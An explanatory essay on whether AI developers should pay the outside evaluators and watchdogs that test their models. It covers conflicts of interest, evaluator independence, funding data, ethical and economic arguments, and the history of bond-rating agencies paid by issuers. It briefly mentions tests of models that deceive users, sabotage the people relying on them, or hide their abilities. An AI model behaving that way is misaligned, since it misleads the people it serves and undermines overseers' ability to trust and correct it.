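# Whether AI developers should fund the external evaluators and watchdogs that scrutinize them

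## Who scrutinizes AI developers from outside, and who pays for it?

Developers, the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, do most of the safety testing themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. Developers often release a model with a system card, a safety report that describes the tests and their results.

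Outsiders check some of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons why they should. A developer's own staff may miss a risk that someone with a different background would notice, and a developer racing its competitors has commercial reasons to judge its precautions sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says more mildly that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence to its methods and supplement its expertise.

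Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had perhaps a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

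### Testing, auditing, investigating and criticizing

External evaluators, the outside organizations that test models or review a developer's safety practices, do several jobs that people often treat as one. The most familiar is testing a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it does. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tests models before their release, as it did recently with GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards switched on. Such a test can establish that a model gives dangerous help, but it is much weaker evidence that a model does not, because the model may be capable of worse behavior than the testers found.

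An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the organization meets a standard. Part of an audit is verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. For example, a developer might claim that only a few named employees can copy a model's files, which an auditor could not confirm by questioning the model.

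METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is an early case. Anthropic had assessed the danger that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would sabotage the work of the people relying on them. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AI audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance, at which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. (Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR.)

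According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most evaluations have given outsiders no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards there are good enough. Demand for audits will still grow, because a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it.

Incident investigators start from something that has gone wrong and work back to the causes. Aviation has standing bodies for this, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, but AI has no established counterpart. The nearest thing is the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, whose entries range from accidents with self-driving cars to invented citations in a machine learning book. The catalog records incidents, but explaining them usually takes data and logs. Kalkar, Chowdhury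 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developers hold those.

Watchdogs monitor and criticize developers in public, whether or not they test any models. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which developers say what dangers they will test for and how they will respond. One such rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives OpenAI's framework 25% on whether third parties replicate the company's evaluations. OpenAI had committed only to "work with" outsiders, and only where it judged that a release warranted deeper testing. A watchdog that works from published documents needs nobody's permission, so a developer can't pressure it by threatening to withdraw access, but it also can't see whether the developer does what it has written down.

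### What a conflict of interest is

A committee of the US Institute of Medicine wrote the most widely used definition of a conflict of interest in a 2009 National Academies report. Under that definition, a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgments about a primary interest. The primary interest is the goal a professional's work is supposed to serve, and a secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to gain or lose.

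*Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* lists the health of patients, the integrity of research and the duties of public office as primary interests. The secondary interests it lists include money, professional advancement and the wish to favor family and friends. In an AI evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate finding that customers, officials and the public can rely on. The evaluator's income, its chance of seeing the next model and the careers of its staff are secondary. None of these is shameful, but the primary interest has what *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* calls a claim to priority. Rules on conflicts of interest are meant to keep secondary interests from dominating the primary one, or appearing to.

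Because the definition refers to a risk, a conflict of interest describes a situation and does not imply dishonesty. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that a conflict requires only the potential for bias, not any particular behavior. If a developer pays an evaluator to test a model, the evaluator has a conflict from the day it signs the contract, and still has one if it later publishes a damning report. Other people cannot observe the evaluator's state of mind, so when a report is favorable, they cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the tester was lenient. This makes even an honest report less useful to them.

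Old conflict-of-interest rules already restricted people because of their positions, without requiring proof of misconduct. In the seventeenth century, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV, barred clergymen and members of parliament from any activity in the jurisdictions that governed water and forests.

People in AI policy sometimes stretch the concept of a conflict of interest too far. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Strong beliefs can bias judgment, but researchers normally have a personal interest in their subject, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats that as part of the role. On this view, believing that AI is dangerous is not in itself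 a conflict of interest, though having a salary that depends on continuing to believe it might be.

### How a developer can influence an evaluator

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. They add two practical conditions, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can keep doing so over time. A developer can interfere with any of these conditions, through payment or in other ways.

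Fees are the most obvious way a developer can influence an evaluator. The developer can hire someone else next time, and Kalkar and colleagues note that an evaluator hoping for repeat business has an incentive to be lenient. The resulting bias may be unconscious. The small number of developers strengthens the incentive, since a single contract can provide a large part of a 20-person organization's income. Larger firms, which may depend less on any one client, are now entering the market too. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

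Some organizations set rules for themselves. In *Support us*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and to charging its partners at least what industry consultants would, so that it does not subsidize them. The pricing rule does not address any wish to keep them as clients. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, which gives it a financial interest in the industry's success even without funding from developers.

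Developers also make donations and offer compute credits, which are free or discounted use of their models or computers. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues classified such support by whether the provider could withdraw it at its own discretion during the funded period. They treated evaluators as controlling philanthropic grants, which could not be withdrawn this way, but as only partly controlling credits. Projects that designed their own evaluations but did not control the resources behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and most of the projects had little in common with the negotiations between large developers and specialist evaluators, but the test is easy to apply there too.

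Giving evaluators access is much less expensive for a developer than funding them, but money cannot replace access. An evaluator with a generous donor still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. It may need access to people as well as files. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and says, "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Evaluators also need time, but Brundage and colleagues found that they rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get days.

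An evaluator needs to stay on good terms with the developer to get access to its next model, so it may hesitate to publish a finding that would annoy the developer, even if the developer never makes a threat. The fear of losing access counts as a secondary interest, just as a fee does, because the benefits that create a conflict of interest can include avoiding harm. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, could see far more, but researchers complained to NPR that OpenAI's first such program fell short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

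After an evaluator has its results, the developer may still control what is published. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts individually, and a contract may give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from a report before publication. Developers also write the system cards, so they choose which outside findings to feature and how to describe them. SecureBio avoids some of this control by publishing some of its own reports separately.

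In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers do not always want reassuring results. A finding that a model can scheme, or is good at hacking, also advertises the model's capabilities, and a developer can promote such findings by granting evaluators access and giving the results space in a system card. This is one commentator's interpretation of the incentives, not a measurement, but it means that an alarming report does not prove the evaluator is independent.

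The last channel is the prospect of a job with a developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, which implies that the people best qualified to audit a developer are also people developers would want to hire. An evaluator's employee who expects to apply to OpenAI in a year has a reason to be tactful now, and disclosing the evaluator's income would not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

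### Tracing the money behind 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most systematic attempt to measure how much outside evaluation developers pay for. It lists all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders.

Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally. Outside evaluators did the remaining 166 or so, slightly more than two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

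The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources that also recur across evaluators. Some repetition would happen by chance in a field this size, so the researchers compared the actual funding with random allocation and found it significantly more concentrated. This concentration makes the field fragile, since a single large funder that changed its priorities could leave several evaluators short of money at once. It also means that two evaluators who agree may be less independent of each other than they look.

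The map is based only on what evaluators and funders disclose, and disclosure is poor. *Audit Cards* (2025), a survey of 24 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, found that most left out conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the organizations that carried them out, which makes it impossible to trace their funders. The map shows that some developers fund their own evaluators, but it cannot put an upper limit on how common this is, because it would tend to miss paid work under confidential contracts.

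The 68% covers only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, and it gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a long review. Plenty of outside work never appears in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, drew on 248 third-party sources and 186 reports that developers issued with their models. It describes the developers' own reporting as sparse and often superficial. So outsiders do a good deal of evaluation when public access is enough, but their work appears less often in the documents that accompany a release, where early access often matters.

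Brundage and colleagues suggest that shortages of time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous outside assessment, since evaluators have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialized tools that developers have. Most of their funding comes from philanthropy and payments from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small for the field to grow with demand. Developers could easily afford to make up the difference, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable report. An evaluator with 20 employees that turns down their money has to find another funder or test fewer models. If it accepts, it can hire more people, but it takes on a conflict of interest with the company whose model it will test.

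## Why might developers owe the money?

Anyone who wants developers to fund their evaluators despite this conflict of interest has to explain why developers owe the money. Climate ethics can help, because philosophers have long argued about who should pay to deal with a danger that some parties create and everyone shares. Mintz-Woo, a philosopher at University College Cork, discusses three answers: the polluters, those who benefit from the pollution, and those who can best afford to pay. Bourban (2023), in *Mitigation Duties*, weighs the case for giving companies, as well as states and individuals, duties to mitigate climate change.

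### Creating the risk

Under the polluter-pays principle, those who cause a problem should pay to deal with it, in proportion to their contribution. Applied to AI, the argument is that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk should pay to have it checked. Developers create such risks by building and releasing advanced models, so on this view they should pay for the checking.

The polluter-pays principle fits AI developers better than it fits many polluters. People who are now dead produced much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and many of them had no way of knowing it was harmful. The companies that build the most advanced models still exist, and many of them publish documents describing the dangers of their own products, so they can't claim they didn't know.

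Developers could owe money for evaluation even though an AI catastrophe, unlike the harm from pollution, may never happen, because they would be paying for a check rather than for damages. Kalkar and colleagues point out that pharmaceutical companies have paid fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their clinical trials since 1992. Even if a company's drug turns out to be harmless, the company has still created the cost of checking it.

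Deciding what "in proportion" means is harder. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is before someone tests it, so a developer's share would have to depend on something cruder, such as the computing power used to train the model. Organizations that adopt AI also create some of the risk. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to see first, for example, adds dangers of its own. Kalkar and colleagues want these organizations to contribute too, once evaluators start checking their systems.

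The argument also applies better to evaluators than to watchdogs. An evaluator that tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons is checking a risk that the developer created. A watchdog that criticizes a developer's lobbying may do the public as much good, but the developer's duty to submit to inspection does not obviously include a duty to fund its critics. Watchdogs have a stronger claim when their work resembles an inspection, as SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks do.

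### Profiting from the risk and being able to pay

Kalkar and colleagues' second reason is that developers profit from their products. If those who gain from a risky activity should pay to keep it safe, then developers, not end users, should pay for verification. But investors, chip makers and customers also gain from AI, so by the same principle each of them should pay part of the bill. Customers may pay some of it anyway, because developers can raise prices to cover a fee.

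Profit is also an awkward measure of benefit. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations. If only profitable companies had to pay, Anthropic would have owed nothing for a quarter in which its revenue was about $17 billion. The argument works only if "benefit" includes revenue and growth.

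The ability-to-pay argument is that someone has to fund evaluation, the cost should fall on those who would feel it least, and developers would hardly feel it. It doesn't depend on who created the need for evaluation or who benefits from it. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. According to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile of the nonprofit METR, METR's operating budget for all of 2025 was about $8.2 million, less than Anthropic spent in two hours at that rate.

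That comparison mixes two years, and Anthropic has grown quickly. Its computing cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and at that rate METR's annual budget would have covered about half a day. Evaluation and research groups have received larger sums since then. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, which would cover about five hours of Anthropic's computing at its more recent rate. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year would cover less than a day.

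METR's cash budget probably understates its resources, because METR also makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models. But free tokens can't cover salaries, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has to compete directly with developers for staff because it needs people who understand how the newest models are trained. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total, $15 million, would cover about three and a half hours of Anthropic's computing.

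These figures show that developers could pay, not that they should. *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that it is much less clear why anyone owes money for a problem once we stop asking who caused it. A sovereign wealth fund could cover METR's budget as easily as Anthropic could, but few people would say the fund has a duty to.

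The essay also warns that charging by ability to pay can create perverse incentives, since it can penalize parties that have more money because they did something valuable, such as consuming less. Similarly, a developer that saved money by training fewer dangerous models could be charged more. Ability to pay is more useful for dividing a bill among parties that already owe something. It could justify asking more of Google than of a startup whose model poses a similar risk.

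### Knowing about the risk but not bearing all of it

Kalkar and colleagues also draw on the economics of accidents. Companies know more than outsiders about the risks of what they do, but may invest too little in understanding or reducing those risks. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that companies should have to fund independent verification, and cite the Harvard economist Steven Shavell in support.

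*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyzes companies that can spend money on care to make accidents less likely. If a company spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h, so the expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. This cost is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A company pays for an accident only if someone sues, and it cannot pay more than it owns. If x is its spending on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, q is the probability of a lawsuit, and y is the value of its assets, the company minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. It takes the ideal amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls parties "judgment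 proof" if they can't pay everything they are legally liable for.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, the developer responsible owns $20 billion, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. A precaution that lowers the probability of the catastrophe from 2% to 1% is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion) but only $100 million to the developer (1% of half of $20 billion). If the precaution costs $300 million, the developer will skip it, despite understanding the risk perfectly.

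Both of Shavell's conditions could plausibly hold for AI. He notes that even a large firm can do more harm than its assets would cover, and that victims may not sue if the harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace. If a terrorist built a weapon with help from several chatbots, the victims might be unable to show which company was responsible. A published evaluation could make such a case easier to prove, so developers have another reason not to commission one.

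This is a good argument for requiring outside checks, but a weaker one for making developers pay for them. In Shavell's basic model, companies know their own risks but lack sufficient reason to act on them. The regulator lacks that information, so it has to set a single standard, which is too lax for dangerous companies and too strict for safe ones.

An evaluator could help the regulator tell companies apart. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. Evaluators may also learn things that no single developer knows, since they can test several companies' models and notice a danger common to all of them. Shavell extended his model to cover a risk that the regulator understands better than the companies do, and found that companies that underestimate it take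 even less care. But a taxpayer-funded evaluator could supply all this information just as well.

One economic reason to charge developers for evaluation is that a fee would make them bear some of the expected cost of the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) showed that judgment-proof parties, who can't pay in full for the harm they cause, engage in harmful activities too often and too carelessly because they don't face the full expected cost. His model covers individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. The fee would have to be much larger than today's evaluation budgets, though, to affect whether a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter trains another model.

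### Why evaluation is underfunded

Even well-meaning developers would probably spend too little on evaluation, because some of what evaluators produce is a public good. People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. If an evaluator publishes a reliable way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, every developer can use the method, including those that didn't help fund the work.

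Suppose such a method costs 100 to develop and is worth 40 to each of five developers. No developer will pay for it alone, because it would lose 60. If all five split the cost, each would pay 20 and come out 20 ahead. But a developer that refuses to pay while the others go ahead gets the full 40 for free. Four developers could still cover the cost at 25 each, and three at about 33 each, but two would have to pay 50 each and would lose money. So if three developers hold out, hoping the others will pay, nobody gets the method.

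The shortfall is worse when most of the benefit goes to the public. If the method were worth only 10 to each developer but 300 to everyone else, it would be worth 350 in all, yet the developers would turn it down even as a group. An agreement among developers would then not be enough, so the funding would have to be required by law or come from taxpayers or donors.

Companies sometimes organize inspections themselves. According to Tech Policy Press, a steam boiler exploded in a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organizations that now check cars and medical devices. The entrepreneurs had a lot to gain, though, since an explosion could wreck the owner's business. Much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who have nothing to do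 with the developer.

A test of one company's unreleased model is closer to an ordinary purchase than the research that makes such tests reliable, because that company gets most of the test's commercial benefit. Developers are therefore more likely to pay for the tests than for the research, which means a developer can't assume that the industry would already be spending more on evaluation if it were worth more. But this doesn't prove that developers owe money for the research, since the public benefits too and could pay through taxes.

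### Having promised outside scrutiny

Some developers have said they will support outside scrutiny. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to support third-party evaluations and external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" without waiting for its rivals to do the same (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

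Someone who makes a promise also has to take the steps needed to keep it. Outside evaluation costs money, so a developer that has promised it must make sure someone pays for it, though that may not have to be the developer. METR runs mainly on donations and says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so Anthropic can keep its promise by giving METR access. If METR's donors stopped giving, Anthropic would have to help find other funding or find another evaluator to keep its promise.

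A promise binds only the companies that made it, and only to what they said. "Support" and "partner with" are vague, so a developer could arguably satisfy either pledge by hiring one evaluator to look briefly at one model.

### Isn't this the government's job?

Governments usually protect the public from dangerous products and pay for it with taxes. Anthropic seems to agree that governments should provide this protection. In a statement about a political donation, it says that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and enforce safe practices with civil penalties.

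There is also an economic case for public funding. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer 2009) argues that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful innovation. When society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, society may benefit from paying to find out in advance how risky firms are. If the public gains from both the innovation and the information, it seems fair for the public to bear some of the cost.

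However, a government can check models itself and still charge developers for it, as the FDA charges drug companies. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, which is compatible with charging the companies it regulates. Where governments have not yet built the capacity to check models, the risks from unchecked models remain, so a developer that believes the state should inspect its models has a reason to pay for a substitute in the meantime.

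### What if rivals don't pay?

A developer that pays for evaluation when its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage. The fee would be small. Tech Policy Press suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. The same percentage of Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 would be $9.4 million, more than METR's budget for 2025. The developer could lose much more if it has to postpone a release, or if the evaluator publishes an embarrassing flaw that a rival's model shares but nobody has looked for there.

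How much competitors' failure to pay excuses a developer depends on what the money is for. A developer's model is just as dangerous whether or not competitors test theirs, so the developer still has a duty to have its own model checked. Competitors' behavior matters more for shared research. In the example of the five developers, one company's contribution of 20 achieves nothing if the other four refuse. A fair duty in that case would be to commit to paying once enough others have committed, and not to lobby against a law that would make everyone pay.

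### Does paying give a developer the right to choose?

Many people who dislike developer funding worry mainly that the developer will pick a friendly evaluator. None of the arguments for making developers pay implies that they should get to choose. A company that owes money for cleaning up a river has no special right to decide who tests the water afterward. Kalkar and colleagues say companies should pay for verification but should neither choose their evaluator nor influence the outcome.

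Anthropic has accepted part of this point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced that it would pay Accenture to evaluate it. A developer has some legitimate interest in who inspects it, since an evaluator could leak its secrets or have ties to a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, a much narrower power than choosing one.

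### Should developers have to prove safety first?

The most radical objection is that outside evaluation gets the burden of proof backward. Leading AI researchers have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely that is. Critics argue that if experts can't agree on whether a research program might kill everyone, the company running it should have to show that it won't. Under outside evaluation, developers instead carry on by default, and a small nonprofit has to show that a particular model is dangerous, often after only a few weeks of testing.

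Reassuring test results are weak evidence of safety, and the UK AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe." But a developer can advertise that outsiders tested its model, and the public may conclude that the situation is under control. On this view, funding evaluators makes AI development that should not be going ahead look legitimate, and it draws talented people away from campaigning for laws that could stop it.

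Critics of current arrangements share some of these worries. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that presenting METR as a meaningful check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight." In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He describes many of its members as deeply intertwined with the industry and with effective altruist charities.

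Defenders of evaluation reply that it will be easier for lawmakers to require safety tests if somebody already knows how to run them. The critics' proposal that developers prove their models are safe would also need evaluators to check the proof. American drug makers have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the FDA still employs reviewers to examine their evidence, partly at the companies' expense. If AI developers had to meet a similar requirement, the case for charging them would be at least as strong as it is now.

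The objection therefore doesn't defeat the duty to pay, but it has more force against voluntary payments that commit the developer to nothing else. If a developer funds a test but remains free to release the model regardless of the result, it has bought information, and perhaps some good publicity, without accepting any burden of proof.

### Does a safety-focused developer owe more?

Anthropic presents itself as especially concerned about safety, but this doesn't affect what it owes if the duty to pay comes from creating a risk. Two developers that release equally dangerous models would then owe the same amount, whatever they say about themselves. A company that often warns of catastrophe can hardly claim it didn't know about the danger, but neither can a quieter rival that signed the Seoul commitments.

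The ethics of promising gives a better reason to expect more. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if you deliberately lead people to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want to be assured of it, you normally have to do it unless they release you. A developer that wins over employees, customers and officials by saying that outsiders will check its work has invited them to rely on that. How much more it owes depends on how specific its statement was. A general statement that a company cares about safety commits it to very little, but Amodei's promise of ongoing access for embedded evaluators is specific enough that people could tell if Anthropic broke it.

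Expecting more of safety-focused developers could backfire if other companies learned from it to promise nothing. The worry about ability to pay is similar, since a charge can fall hardest on those who have behaved well. The risk is smaller if every developer owes the cost of checking its own models and specific promises only add to that, because a developer that promised nothing would still have to pay for the basic checks.

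## What went wrong when bond issuers paid for their own ratings?

Since the 1970s, most companies that sell bonds have both chosen the agency that rates their debt and paid its fee, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Economists have studied how this affected the ratings, so bonds offer some of the best evidence on what might happen if AI developers chose and paid their own evaluators. Developers could also be required to pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator.

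### How issuers came to pay

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On S&P's scale, the safest bonds get AAA, followed by AA, A and BBB. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade," and anything lower is "speculative grade," or junk. By some counts, three agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) issued about 98% of all ratings, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

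Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Economists usually give two reasons for the change. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them. The bankruptcy of the railroad company Penn Central in 1970 also frightened investors and made other borrowers more willing to pay for a good rating. With issuers paying, the agencies could give their ratings to the public for free.

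Government rules gave issuers another reason to want high ratings. US regulators began using ratings in 1936 to limit which bonds banks could hold. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) gives more recent examples: many pension funds and money market funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and the amount of capital insurers need depends on the ratings of what they own. From 1975 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), designated the agencies whose ratings counted under such rules. Seven firms once had this status, but mergers cut the number to three, and the SEC did not add a fourth until 2003.

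A fund that can hold only investment-grade bonds will pay more for a bond rated BBB− than for the same bond rated BB+, whatever its manager thinks of the borrower. Issuers therefore pay for ratings partly to make their bonds eligible for such funds, as well as to inform investors. In the model of Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), agencies generally publish informative ratings even though issuers pay them. But if the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agencies stop gathering information and just sell high ratings, especially for complex securities. The economists Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did.

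### When it pays to inflate a rating

Rating agencies have always replied that cheating would put them out of business, because nobody would buy ratings from an agency that investors had stopped believing. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) shows when this defense holds. In its model, the agency sets a fee, examines the bond and proposes a rating, and the issuer then decides whether to buy it. No issuer will buy a bad rating, so the agency gets its fee only for a good one. If the agency gives a good rating to a bond it has found to be bad, and the bond defaults, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore it from then on.

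Suppose the agency's analysis says a bond is bad. Let f be the fee, e the probability that the analysis is right, p the probability that a bad bond defaults, and R the future profit the agency would lose if investors caught it lying. In the model, good bonds never default, so the chance of exposure is e × p. The agency inflates the rating if

f > e × p × R.

For example, suppose the fee is $1 million, the analysis is right 80% of the time, half of all bad bonds default, and the agency's reputation is worth $3 million. Lying would cost the agency an expected $1.2 million (0.8 × 0.5 × $3 million), which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. If the economy is booming and only 20% of bad bonds default, the expected cost of lying falls to $480,000. That is less than the fee, so the agency inflates the rating even though its reputation is worth as much as before.

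An agency loses more by being honest when the issuer is a repeat client. If the issuer would also take its next two bonds to another agency, an honest rating costs the agency $3 million in fees, and it would lie even in the example's bad times. Bolton and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings for repeat issuers and large ones. They cite an SEC sample of securities backed by risky "subprime" mortgages, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of business.

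The model overstates the power of reputation. It assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues themselves call a somewhat extreme assumption. Real agencies can say they were unlucky. On the other hand, the agency in the model cares only about money, while real analysts may have professional pride.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, studied how reputation builds up over time and found that it keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time. A good reputation gives the agency more to lose, but it also lets the agency charge for ratings that investors will believe. An agency can therefore build trust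 for years and then profit from inflated ratings. This makes past honesty weaker evidence of future honesty than it seems, at least when most of the money comes from one kind of client.

### How honest raters can produce biased ratings

Ratings can be too high even if no agency lies. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent, average zero and follow the same bell curve. The issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the best one. On average, the highest of three such errors is about 0.85 standard deviations above zero, so the published rating is too favorable by that much. With two agencies the average bias would be 0.56 standard deviations, and with five it would be 1.16.

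Rating shopping matters even more when a bond only has to clear a threshold. If a bond falls short of investment grade by one standard deviation, an honest agency has about a 16% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of three will pass it is about 40%. Agencies that use similar data and methods will make some of the same mistakes, so issuers gain less by shopping among them. If half the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the bias from choosing the best of three falls from 0.85 to about 0.6 standard deviations.

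The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this in 2009 to explain why inflated ratings became a problem so long after issuers began to pay. If the typical error on a simple corporate bond is a fifth of a grade, the best of three ratings is on average only about 0.17 grades too high, so an issuer gains little by shopping around. If the typical error on a complicated new security is two grades, the bias is 1.7 grades. In their account, agencies disagreed more as securities became more complex, which gave issuers a reason to shop around.

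In practice, issuers could easily shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues quote the SEC's finding that an agency typically got paid only if it issued the rating. They also quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, who said in 2008, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." He added that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it. Investors who knew that an issuer had asked three agencies could mark down the published rating to compensate, but they couldn't do so if they saw one rating and assumed the issuer had asked only one agency.

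Inflated ratings and ratings shopping need different remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big agencies under which issuers would pay for a rating up front, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around and hide the ratings they dislike. Preventing that would also require the publication of every rating an issuer requests. Even then, an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues suggest oversight of its methods.

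### Did ratings rise when issuers started paying?

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds, so S&P's later switch to charging issuers was close to an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began to charge issuers in July 1974, and then S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

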